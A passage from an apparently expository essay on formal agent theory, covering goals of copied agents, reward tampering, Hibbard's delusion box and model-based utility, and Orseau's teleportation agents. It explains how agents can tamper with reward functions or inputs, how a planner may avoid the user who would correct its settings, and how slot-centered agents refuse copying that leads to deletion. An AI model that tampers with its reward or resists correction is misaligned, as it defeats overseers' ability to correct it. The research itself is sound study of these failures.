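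But the *h* in −ρ(*h*) is still the agent's own history. Suppose ρ(*h*) is 0.001 when the technician copies a knowledge-seeking robot. L then uses a telescope with eight equally likely readings, while R looks at a wall it can predict perfectly. L's remaining weight falls to 0.000125 and R's stays at 0.001. If the robots swapped places, their weights would swap too. Each robot wants the telescope for itself, so the preference is indexical even though neither robot wants to deceive itself.

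The conflict is milder than with reward, because L can tell R what it saw. If R trusts the message, R rules out the same worlds that L did, and L loses nothing. The two robots can often gain by dividing up the exploring and exchanging reports. But R gets no utility from a discovery it never hears about. An agent that wanted discoveries to be made by anyone would value L's reading even if L never reported it.

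In the same interview, Orseau asked how we could identify an AI as a single entity if it can duplicate itself and spread over many computers. The knowledge-seeking formula doesn't help, because it also needs a single history.

Ring and Orseau's agent also works only in deterministic worlds, because it treats random noise as information. Orseau said it might stare at a detuned television forever. *AIXIjs* demonstrates this with a grid in which a tile next to the starting position produces random percepts. Two agents that seek unpredictable percepts stay and watch the tile, while a third goes off to explore. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes the two designs as entropy-seeking and information-seeking. Researchers repaired the flaw with the information-seeking design, which values changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in.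 Noise doesn't change those beliefs. Two entropy-seeking copies of a robot would both want the only television. Two information-seeking copies wouldn't want it, but they would both still want the telescope, because each seeks knowledge only for itself.

An impersonal goal does not necessarily keep an agent from deceiving itself. If L and R both want to maximize the number arriving at port 0417, they would agree to program a delusion box to send that port the highest possible number. A designer who wants agents to have an impersonal goal and also resist self-deception has to provide for each separately.

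### Changing the function or changing its input

The computer next to the robot and the delusion box let an agent cheat in two different ways. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function, which is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with its input. An agent can tamper with the function by, for example, editing its code or manipulating the feedback that trains it. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

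The paper illustrates tampering with the function in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area})$$

Each θ is a setting of +1 or −1 that the agent can switch by stepping on a tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the settings. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both to +1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

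The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge all future outcomes by the current reward function. Write *S<sub>t</sub>* for the state of the world at step *t*, and Θ<sub>*t*</sub> for the settings at that step. An agent planning at step *k* then replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

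Suppose the settings are already correct, and the agent could bring one diamond and two rocks into the area. An ordinary reward maximizer that switches the rock setting first gets 1 + 2 = 3 at each step once everything is there, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. An agent that scores the same collection by the current settings values it at 1 − 2 = −1, so it gains nothing by switching.

The agent may still want to stop other people from changing its current function. If it expects its later self to act on whatever function it has then, it will avoid the user in the example and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though the current function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it will end up collecting diamonds as intended. Both results assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

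Neither version prevents tampering with the input. In a variant of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can get the most reward by attaching four fake diamonds to its view and then going to the goal area. The current reward function also counts the fake diamonds, so judging the future by that function doesn't help. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues (2016) show that a chess agent that judges the future by its current utility function won't replace that function with one that always returns 1, because its later self would play worse. But their proof doesn't rule out the agent changing the chess program so that it gives a high reward without a win. The 2021 paper deals with input tampering separately, for instance by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

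If a copied robot judges its plans by the current function and stores that function in its program, both copies have it, and R can still evaluate its plans when no reward reaches it. But the new sum changes only which settings the robot uses, not whose diamonds the function counts. If the function counts diamonds in a shared goal area, L and R want the same outcome. L may even want to protect R's function from changes, because R's work also brings in diamonds. If it counts diamonds in the robot's own camera view, each copy wants the diamonds in front of its own camera, and fixing the function only makes that preference last.

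## Agents that value states of the world

A utility function can also score the world the agent believes it is in, including parts it can't currently see. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as a remedy for the delusion box, starting from the example of his own dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness, and he judged it by his mental picture of the house, built from what he saw and heard. Watching a film would change what he saw but not that judgment, because he would know the film was make-believe.

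A world-state-utility agent also maximizes a function, in this case of the state of the world as its model describes it. The model comes from the history, so the utility is still a function of the history. *Estimate* from the lamp example is a simple case, but whoever wrote it had to know there was a lamp in the yard. Hibbard's construction is for an agent that has to find out what its world contains.

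### Two steps from history to utility

The agent begins by inferring a model. Hibbard's models are programs that may involve chance. *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would produce the observations in history *h* in response to the agent's actions. As in AIXI, the prior weight ρ(*q*) halves with each extra bit of program length. The agent adopts the program with the largest product:

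$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

In an example from the paper, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that models a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior weight is twice as large, and the agent adopts it. After ten observations with eight 1s, the probabilities are about 0.0067 under the first program and 0.0010 under the coin program, so the agent adopts the first despite its lower prior weight. Unlike AIXI, which would keep both programs and weight them, Hibbard's agent keeps only the best one.

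The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states. A program that explains the observations usually has variables that no sensor reports. If *z* is one possible history of those variables and *q* is the adopted program, then

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Suppose *u<sub>q</sub>* is 1 when a generator is running and 0 when it isn't. If the model gives a 70% chance that the generator is running, the utility of the history is 0.7.

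The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to something in its model. For example, the function could be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent spends a training period learning its model, finds the parts that correspond to John Smith and his health, and then maximizes the function. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A match can also change. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that the utility function depends on the entire history because the model does.

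### Guessing a hidden signal

Hibbard's main worked example is a world with three signals, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. They change at every step by these rules:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\ \text{xor}\ v_{t-1}\ \text{(with probability 0.99)},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

Here "xor" means that *s* becomes true if exactly one of the other two signals was true. In the remaining 1% of cases, *s* takes the opposite value. The agent has two sensors, which show *s* and *v*. At each step it guesses true or false, and it can also use the delusion box, a switch that replaces both sensor readings with values the agent chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when its guess matches the signal its sensors don't show, and 0 otherwise.

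The agent first has to discover that a hidden signal exists. Apart from the occasional random change, the sensor readings repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't track a position in a seven-step cycle. The cycle also usually resumes in the right place after the agent turns the box on and off, so something other than the sensors must store the position. The shortest program that explains all this has three variables, and no sensor shows the third, *r*.

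An agent that leaves its sensors alone always knows *r*, because *r* is the value of *s* from one step earlier, so it scores 1 every time. With the box on, it would have to calculate *r* from its last real readings, and the 1% errors would accumulate. Its best guess would be right about 72% of the time after about 70 steps, and about 51% after 350. The fake readings can't make up for this, because the agent's model includes the fact that it chose them, so the agent leaves the box off.

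In a second example, a sensor shows the signal that the agent values. The signal is set to a random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict the next value. By watching the sensor, the agent can be certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If the box were always on, the agent would average 0.5.

Hibbard explains these results by saying that agents of this kind need accurate estimates to get more utility. That is true when the utility comes from a correct guess, but not for every function of the world. As with *Estimate* and the window, a robot that values John Smith's health gains nothing just by looking at him. It has a reason to look only if it could use what it learns, for instance by fetching a doctor. The robot still gains nothing from the delusion box, but if it can't affect John Smith's health, it has no reason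 to avoid the box either. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. His approach also depends on a good model. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. He regards this as a much simpler kind of failure than self-deception, which seems right, but his remedy still works only as well as the agent's learning.

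### Basing reward on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a remedy for input tampering, such as taping fake diamonds to a camera. An agent that plans with a learned model often keeps a belief state *B<sub>t</sub>*, which summarizes whatever in its history is relevant to predicting what comes next. This could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The remedy is to give the reward function this belief state instead of the latest observation *O<sub>t</sub>*:

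$$R(O_t;\Theta)\quad\longrightarrow\quad R(B_t;\Theta)$$

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, because trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. The real diamonds may therefore reappear in future observations, so keeping track of them helps a model trained to predict those observations. A reward function that uses the real diamonds' positions from the belief state does not reward fakes.

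However, the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that a lamp is on as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one encoding would encourage the opposite behavior if the model switched to the other. Depending on how it plans, an agent may try to protect its model from such changes or be indifferent to them, just as with changes to its reward function.

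Copying makes the coding problem worse. L and R start with the same model and the same reward function, but if each keeps training its model on its own experience, their codes could diverge. In the extreme case, R's code reverses, and R works to turn the lamp off while L works to keep it on, even though neither reward function has changed. Their goals now differ, but neither is indexical, since each concerns the lamp and not the robot. Engineers could prevent this by updating the reward function whenever the model's code changes.

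Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function could give reward only when the task is clearly complete, which would encourage the agent to find out whether it is. This gives copies a reason to compete for evidence. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.5, and a robot gets a reward of 1 if it is at least 95% sure that the lamp is on. A robot with a window onto the yard expects 0.5, and a robot without one gets nothing, so each wants the window for itself. A belief-based reward avoids this conflict when, like *Estimate*, it equals the expected value of something in the world. Hibbard's formula meets this condition if *u<sub>q</sub>* depends only on *z*. Otherwise the robot may care about its own state of mind.

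### Three goals about batteries

Suppose L's body contains battery 7 and R's contains battery 8. A technician has 10 units of charge to put into one of the batteries. The table shows what the robots want under three goals, both in this case and if battery 7 is so worn that it would store only 6 of the 10 units.

| Goal | Both batteries store all 10 units | Battery 7 stores only 6 units |
|---|---|---|
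| Charge in all batteries | Neither robot has a preference | Both choose battery 8 |
| Charge in battery number 7 | Both choose battery 7 | Both choose battery 7 |
| Charge in my battery | L chooses 7, R chooses 8 | L chooses 7, R chooses 8 |

The charge in a battery is a fact about the world under all three goals, and a robot with an accurate model can't satisfy any of them by tampering with a gauge. But only the first two give the copies a common goal. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let *c<sub>b</sub>*(*W*) be the charge of battery *b* in world *W*, and let *b*(*i*) be the battery in the body of instance *i*. The three utility functions are then

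$$\sum_b c_b(W),\qquad c_7(W),\qquad c_{b(i)}(W)$$

The third function contains *i*, so the robots rank the same worlds differently.

Moral philosophers make the same distinction, between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes Thomas Nagel's method of writing a reason as a general rule for any person *p* and checking whether the rule's condition mentions *p*. "If an act will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote it" is neutral, but it becomes relative if "someone" is replaced with "*p*'s friend". For Derek Parfit, a neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while a relative one gives different people different aims. A designer who wants copies to share a goal can apply Nagel's check to the utility function and remove anything that refers back to the agent.

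Hibbard's own example fails this check. The agent gets utility when its own guess is correct, and it has to guess the signal that its own sensors don't show. If L and R both had this utility function and there was only one working set of sensors, each would want the set for itself. If L's sensors showed *s* and *v* while R's showed *s* and *r*, L would try to guess *r* and R would try to guess *v*. The goal "John Smith is healthy" has neither problem. Hibbard's example shows that an agent can value states of the world and refuse the delusion box while its copies still come into conflict.

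Copies with a common goal can also work against each other if they have seen different things. Suppose both robots want charge in all batteries. They have one cable and two sockets, A and B, only one of which is live, and at first they think each is equally likely to be live. L then takes a meter reading that is four times as likely if A is live as if B is, and R takes one that is nine times as likely if B is live as if A is. L now gives A a probability of 80%, R gives B a probability of 90%, and they pull the cable in opposite directions. If they exchange readings, and the errors in the two readings are independent, both give B a probability of about 69%, and L helps R plug the cable into B.

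This is easy because their shared past gave them the same starting probabilities. Neither robot has a reason to lie about its reading, since a mistake by either one hurts both. If each robot wanted charge in its own battery and the cable could reach only one of them, the robots could learn where the power was by exchanging readings, but that would not settle which of them got it.

### When the room is copied too

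A designer who doesn't know whom or what the agent should serve may specify it through the agent's own history. Suppose the robot's goal is the health of "the person who instructs me", and Ann has instructed it for months. If the technician copies only the robot and Ann keeps instructing both copies, both serve Ann. If Bob later takes over instructing R, the robots may serve different people, like the delivery drones whose rule named whoever placed the order. The designer could prevent this by replacing the phrase with Ann's name and a detailed description of her.

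That no longer works if the technician duplicates the room and Ann as well. L and R wake in identical rooms, each with one Ann. The two women have the same name, face and voice, and both remember instructing the robot. Suppose both women are ill and there is only one dose of medicine. Each robot wants it for the Ann in its own room. By the swap test, this preference is indexical. It isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, because each robot might drain its own battery to save the Ann it serves.

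Specifications that used to pick out the same person now come apart:

| Specification | Whom L serves | Whom R serves |
|---|---|---|
| The person now in the room with me | The Ann in L's room | The Ann in R's room |
| The person who gave the instructions I remember from before the copying | The original Ann | The original Ann |
| Everyone who fits Ann's description | Both Anns | Both Anns |
| The only person who fits Ann's description | Nobody | Nobody |

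The second specification refers to the robot's own memory, but it gives both copies the same goal because their memories come from the same events. A specification that refers to the agent therefore gives copies different goals only if it picks out different things for each copy. R might have to abandon the Ann in its room once it learned that she was the duplicate. The specification would also fail if the copying process split Ann into two people with an equal claim to be the original. The fourth specification fails because it requires a unique match. Hibbard anticipated this problem when he noted that a specification might fit several variables in the model.

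The philosopher P. F. Strawson used the possibility of duplicates to ask how thoughts and words can be about one particular thing. *Transcendental response* (2022), a university handout on his argument, uses the composer Mahler as an example. Any description of Mahler might also fit someone in a duplicate region elsewhere in the universe. A speaker can rule out the duplicate by connecting Mahler to something present, such as the music now playing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* (2009), Strawson thought that we ultimately identify distant things by their place in a framework of space and time centered on what we currently perceive.

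If only the room is duplicated, the designer can avoid centering the framework on the robot, because "the Ann closer to the Greenwich observatory" picks out the same woman for L and R. But if Greenwich and every other landmark the robots could use are duplicated too, any description that fits one Ann also fits the other. Each robot can then single out an Ann only by her relation to itself.

### Whether a learned model needs a pointer

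A model learned from one agent's inputs has to account for why the agent receives those inputs and not someone else's. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that even a perfect theory of the universe is of little use for prediction until it includes the observer's location. He divides a complete model into a program *q*, which generates the universe, and a program *s*, which extracts what one observer sees. The best model of a given set of observations is the pair with the smallest total length:

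$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

Locating an observer can take little information. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 bits to pick out one human among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. Telling L from R would take about one more bit.

Once they have seen the letters on their walls, L and R can have the same *q* and differ only in *s*. A utility function that depends only on the universe *q* generates is then the same for both. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, similarly separate the state, which gives the position of every atom, from the observation, which is the part the agent sees. So in principle an agent's model can contain a pointer to the agent even if its goal does not.

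Practical learners may not separate the two so cleanly. L's model has to predict only L's inputs, and the simplest program that does this might describe only L's building. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model on predictions encourages it to represent something only if future observations might reveal it. If the copies work in separate buildings and never hear from each other, "charge in all batteries" could come to mean the batteries in L's building for L and those in R's building for R. The limits of each robot's model would then have the same effect as adding the word "my" to its goal.

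The specification can also bring in a pointer. To match a photograph of Ann to someone in *q*, the robot must work out how that person would look through its own camera, which requires *s*. This is harmless if both robots pick the same woman, but two exact duplicates of Ann would match the photograph equally well. The robot would then need another rule to choose between them. "The one I can see" would be a natural rule, but it could lead the two robots to pick different women.

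*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, instead uses hypotheses that cover both physical states and computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. A goal that depended only on which computations run would be the same for L and R. It also couldn't favor one Ann over the other while both were running exactly the same computation. But the designer would still have to specify which computations count as Ann, and that could be as hard as matching a photograph.

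A model learned from one agent's inputs therefore probably needs some pointer to that agent. A designer can still try to keep the pointer out of the goal, or make sure that it leads every copy to the same thing. The designer of a reward maximizer doesn't have this choice, because the agent's goal is the pointer itself, "whatever arrives at this input". The table compares the three types of agent, assuming that each understands how the faking device works.

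| Agent | What it values | What it does with a device that fakes its inputs | Whether its copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | The reward arriving at its own input | Uses it to set its reward to the maximum | Not if their rewards can differ |
| Observation-utility agent | A fixed function of its own history | Uses it if the faked history scores higher, which a function that takes the agent's actions into account can prevent | Usually not, unless the function only estimates something in the world they share |
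| World-state-utility agent | The state of the world as its model describes it | Gains nothing from it, and avoids it when accurate information would help it act | Yes, if the goal picks out the same thing for every copy, as "battery number 7" does and "my battery" doesn't |

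## Before copying: which future inputs count as the agent's own

If the charging robot has a say in whether the technician copies it, it has to decide the evening before, while it still has only one input. Laurent Orseau studied this kind of decision in two papers. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) extends AIMU and AIXI to worlds that can copy and delete agents. Its companion, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, works out which teleportation offers these agents would accept.

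In Derek Parfit's teleportation thought experiment, a machine scans a traveler's body while taking it apart, sends the data to Mars, and builds an identical body there out of new matter. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, and others think the traveler dies and a replica takes over. Software can already be teleported by moving a running program from one robot to another. Orseau proposes offering an agent a reward for teleporting and seeing whether it accepts.

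### Slots and copy sets

A slot is a place where one agent can run, such as a computer or a robot body. The slots are numbered, and at the start only slot 1 contains an agent. At each time step, every agent sends an action, then the environment copies or deletes agents, and then every agent that still exists receives an observation that includes its reward. The *copy set* of a slot is the set of slots that receive its contents:

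| Copy set of slot 1 | What happens to the agent in slot 1 |
|---|---|
| {1} | It stays where it is |
| {1, 2} | It stays, and a copy of it appears in slot 2 |
| {2} | It moves to slot 2 |
| Empty | The environment deletes it |

The environment can't read the programs it copies. The agents can't see their slot numbers, the copy sets or each other's actions, so an agent knows only its own history, which its copies inherit. Because observations arrive after the copying, two copies can already differ at the first step.

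Orseau also rules out interaction between agents. What happens to an agent can depend on its history, its action and the slot numbers involved, but not on what other agents do. The technical reason is that AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so a world with a second AIXI in it would not be among those it considers. The grain of truth problem is to find beliefs under which each agent gives some probability to what the others will really do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved it with a class of environments that can contain other agents of equal power, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the same methods further. Even if interaction were allowed, the robot would still need a rule for whose rewards to count.

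### Candidates for "the agent's future"

AIMU maximizes its future reward, and Orseau found no single obvious way to carry that over to an agent with copies. He lists several definitions of the agent's future that he considers valid. The agent could count the rewards that arrive:

- in slot 1;
- in the slot it occupies now;
- at the first of its copies;
- at all of its copies, with weights;
- at whichever copies get the lowest reward;
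- at every agent with exactly the same history, whether or not they share an ancestor;
- at every agent that shares an ancestor with it;
- at step *t*, in the slot whose number is the *t*-th prime;
- at every agent that has at some point output the actions 11011.

We can rule out the last two by requiring a definition to agree with AIMU when nobody ever copies or moves the agent. An agent that stays in slot 1 would get nothing from the prime-numbered slots, because 1 isn't prime. But the other seven all pass this test, and they disagree about the charging robot. Suppose one body wakes next to the weak socket, where its rewards have a discounted sum of 1.355, and the other wakes in an empty hall and gets nothing. Seen from that morning, the copying is worth:

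| What the robot counts | Old body wakes at the socket | New body wakes at the socket |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the old body | 1.355 | 0 |
| Rewards of both copies, weighted equally | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Rewards of the worse-off copy | 0 | 0 |

Orseau develops three of the definitions into full agents. One is copy-centered and two are slot-centered.

### The copy-centered agent

The copy-centered agent counts the future rewards of all its copies. Orseau calls it a "contentist" because its identity follows the contents of its memory.

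Orseau divides a weight of 1 equally among the copies that exist at the next step, and says that this choice is arbitrary. Giving every copy a weight of 1 could leave the agent unable to compare actions. If the number of copies doubled at every step and the discount factor γ were 0.9, the total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step, and the weighted sum of rewards could be infinite for every action.

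The agent also needs to estimate which slot it is in, since the same action can have different results in different slots. Write μ(*h<sup>i</sup>* = *h*) for the probability that slot *i* contains an agent with history *h*. An agent with that history gives slot *i* the probability

$$P^i(h)=\frac{\mu(h^i=h)}{\sum_j \mu(h^j=h)}$$

For example, if slot 3 is certain to contain an agent with this history and slot 8 has a 50% chance of containing one, the agent gives slot 3 a probability of 1/1.5, or two thirds, and slot 8 one third.

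Now write *i* → *j* for the event that the environment copies slot *i* into slot *j*. After history *h* and action *a*, the weight of the copy in slot *j* is

$$P^{ij}(ha)=\frac{\mu(i\to j\mid i,ha)}{\sum_k \mu(i\to k\mid i,ha)}$$

If the environment is deterministic, this is 1 divided by the number of copies. The value of an action is then

$$V^{\text{cpy}}(h,a)=\sum_i P^i(h)\sum_j P^{ij}(ha)\sum_o \mu(i\to j,\,o\mid i,ha)\,\big[\,r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{cpy}}(hao)\,\big]$$

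The agent averages over the slots it might be in now, then over the copies it will have at the next step, then over what each copy might observe. For each possibility, it adds the immediate reward *r*(*o*) to the discounted value of continuing from there.

The formula goes wrong when the copying is random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the program moves to body A or body B, and it gets a reward of 1 in either. Only one copy ever exists, and it is certain to get its reward. But the formula multiplies each body's weight of one half by its probability of one half, which gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Averaging first over the copies that exist in each outcome, and then over the outcomes, would give the correct answer of 1. The problem doesn't affect Orseau's two experiments, because the agent's action fully determines the copying in both.

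In the slides for a talk on the papers, Orseau gives two interpretations of the copy-centered agent: it may care about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. The value function is the same either way, so the agent treats being copied into a good body and a bad one like a coin toss between the two.

Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, independently proposed weighting possible futures by similarity. A future mind-state *b* gets a weight of roughly 2<sup>−*K*(*b*|*a*)</sup>, where *K*(*b*|*a*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *b* from the present mind-state *a*. A future that takes three more bits to produce than another gets about an eighth of the weight. To decide whether to teleport, a traveler divides the weight of the person who would exist a day after teleporting by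 the weight of the person who would exist after staying home. If the ratio is close to 1, teleporting is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to 0, teleporting amounts to suicide.

This avoids an arbitrary split among copies, but it also gives some weight to strangers, because their mind-states are somewhat similar to the traveler's. Leuenberger accepts this and uses the weights to ask whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. The weights are also not computable, so the theory's formula for deciding about the teleporter can't produce an actual decision.

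### The slot-centered agents

A slot-centered agent counts only the rewards delivered to one slot. Orseau calls it a "locationist". The static version has a fixed slot written into its goal, and Orseau compares this slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximize while ignoring every other account. If the slot is *i*, the value is

$$V^{\text{sta},i}(h,a)=\sum_o \mu(i\to i,\,o\mid i,ha,\ \text{always in } i)\,\big[\,r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{sta},i}(hao)\,\big]$$

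The condition "always in *i*" means that the agent has never left the slot. If it moves away, it expects no further reward, even if it could return. Without this condition, the agent would have to consider what other agents might do in its slot, which the ban on interaction excludes. Every copy of a static agent cares about the same slot, so the goal works like "maximize the number arriving at port 0417".

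The dynamic version first estimates which slot it is in and then cares about that one:

$$V^{\text{dyn}}(h,a)=\sum_i P^i(h)\,V^{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)$$

$$V^{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)=\sum_o \mu(i\to i,\,o\mid i,ha)\,\big[\,r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{dyn},i}(hao,\,a')\,\big]$$

Here *a′* is the action the agent will choose at the next step, when it again estimates its slot and maximizes *V*<sup>dyn</sup>. The agent has to plan around *a′* because Orseau requires time consistency, meaning that the action an agent predicts it will take in a situation must be the one it takes when that situation arises.

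This requirement can give a dynamic agent a reason to refuse a copy that takes nothing from its slot. Suppose the robot is in slot 1 and knows it. The technician offers to put a copy in slot 2, and the two robots would wake up with identical histories. In the morning, charger A gives a reward of 6 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, while charger B gives 4 in either.

If the robot refuses the copying, it will know in the morning that it is in slot 1, so it will choose charger A and get 6. If it accepts, each robot will think it has a 50% chance of being in slot 1. A will then be worth 3 on average and B will be worth 4, so both robots will choose B, and slot 1 will get only 4. The robot in the evening cares only about slot 1, so it refuses. A static agent devoted to slot 1 would be indifferent to the copying, because both copies would choose A for the sake of slot 1, including the one in slot 2, which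 would get nothing from it.

### Cutting and pasting

In the first experiment, the agent chooses at every step whether to stay in its slot for a reward of *R′* or move to the next slot for a reward of *R*. There is never more than one agent.

The copy-centered agent moves whenever *R* is greater than *R′*. Its later options are the same in any slot, so it compares *R* + γ*V* with *R′* + γ*V*, and the γ*V* terms cancel. Both slot-centered agents stay as long as *R′* is positive, however large *R* is, because the reward for moving arrives in a slot they don't care about.

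AIMU has no direct counterpart here because it must know a true environment with a single stream of percepts. Ordinary AIXI can still be used, because it needs only a history, and the agents in the slots build their histories in the usual way. To AIXI, teleportation is just a sudden change in what it observes. Orseau proves that, after a suitable history, AIXI chooses the action with the higher reward if the difference exceeds a small margin, which can be made as small as we like with a long enough history. The proof relies on a simple one-agent explanation that always fits what the agent sees, in which moving gives reward *R* and staying gives reward *R′*. Experience keeps ruling out environments that predict something else, until those left have too little weight to change the decision.

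### Copying first and deleting later

The second experiment separates copying from deletion. If the agent accepts, the environment copies it into another slot, where the copy gets *R*. The original stays in the old slot, gets 0, and disappears one step later. If the agent refuses, it stays and gets *R′*. Accepting eventually leaves one agent in a new slot, as in the first experiment, but for one step there are two agents.

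The rewards after each choice don't depend on earlier choices, so the copy-centered agent's best policy is to accept every time or refuse every time. Refusing every time gives

$$V_{\text{stay}}=R'+\gamma R'+\gamma^2R'+\cdots=\frac{R'}{1-\gamma}$$

Accepting gives half the weight to a copy that gets *R* and can accept again, and half to a copy that gets 0 and has no future:

$$V_{\text{copy}}=\tfrac12\,(R+\gamma V_{\text{copy}})+\tfrac12\,(0+\gamma\cdot 0)$$

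Solving for *V*<sub>copy</sub> gives *R*/(2 − γ), so the agent accepts only if

$$R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, *R* must be more than 11 times *R′*, and with γ = 0.99 it must be more than 101 times *R′*.

*R* must be large because the agent stands to lose half of its later reward. If *R′* is 1 and γ is 0.9, staying is worth 10, of which 1 is the next reward and 9 is everything after it. If the agent accepts once and then stays put forever, it keeps half of the 9 and gets half of *R*. Half of *R* must make up for the missing 5.5, so *R* must be more than 11. A more patient agent stands to lose more. As γ approaches 1, the value of staying grows without limit, while the value of accepting every time never exceeds *R*.

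The jump from a factor of 1 to a factor of 11 is hard to defend. The only difference between the experiments is a copy that exists for one step. The equal weights cause the jump, because they count a copy fully if it exists at the next step at all, no matter how briefly it will last. If the doomed copy had a weight *w* instead of one half, the condition would be

$$R>R'\,\frac{1-(1-w)\gamma}{(1-w)(1-\gamma)}$$

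With γ = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, for instance, *R* would need to be only about 2.1 times *R′*, so the factor of 11 depends heavily on a weighting that Orseau chose arbitrarily. Someone who expects to wake up as one of the two copies at random might still defend that weighting, because on their view accepting carries a 50% chance of having one step left to live.

If *R′* is positive, the dynamic slot-centered agent refuses no matter how much reward it is offered, because its own slot would get 0 and then nothing. A static agent that knows its slot would be deleted refuses for the same reason. The table summarizes the results for positive *R′*, leaving out the small margin for AIXI.

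| Agent | Accepts cutting and pasting | Accepts copying and later deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centered | If *R* > *R′* | If *R* > *R′*(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Slot-centered | Never | Never |
| Ordinary AIXI, with enough experience | If *R* > *R′* | If *R* > *R′* |

### Why AIXI never expects deletion

AIXI treats the two experiments alike because its history looks the same in both whenever it has to choose. Every time it accepted in the past, it got *R* and carried on. The originals that got 0 had evidence for one step that something was wrong, but the environment deleted them before they could face another offer. Orseau calls this a kind of anthropic effect.

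AIXI also can't represent the true situation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment will overwrite its policy. Each of its candidate environments produces a single stream of percepts, so none of them describes a world in which one body gets *R* while another gets 0. The closest candidate is a lottery in which accepting brings *R* half the time, and otherwise brings 0 followed by death. If AIXI believed in this lottery, it would require the same minimum *R* as the copy-centered agent. But each time it survives, the lottery's probability halves relative to that of the candidate in which accepting is safe.

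Suppose *R* is 5, *R′* is 1 and γ is 0.9, and these are the only two candidates. Accepting every time is worth about 4.5 if the lottery is real and 50 if accepting is safe, while staying is worth 10. The agent should accept if it gives the lottery a probability below 88%. An agent that starts out 99% sure of the lottery refuses. But if the technician forces it through the procedure four times, the surviving copy gives the lottery a probability of only about 86%, and it accepts voluntarily from then on.

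Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general result of this kind for a single agent. Some of AIXI's candidate environments may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities they give to the next percept can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They show that each time AIXI survives a real risk, it shifts its belief toward a version of the environment without the risk. Its estimate of the danger along the path it takes eventually falls to zero, whatever the true danger is. But AIXI has to take risks for this to happen. If it always avoids a cliff, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe, and it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. Similarly, an AIXI that has always refused to teleport has no evidence from past teleportations that it would survive.

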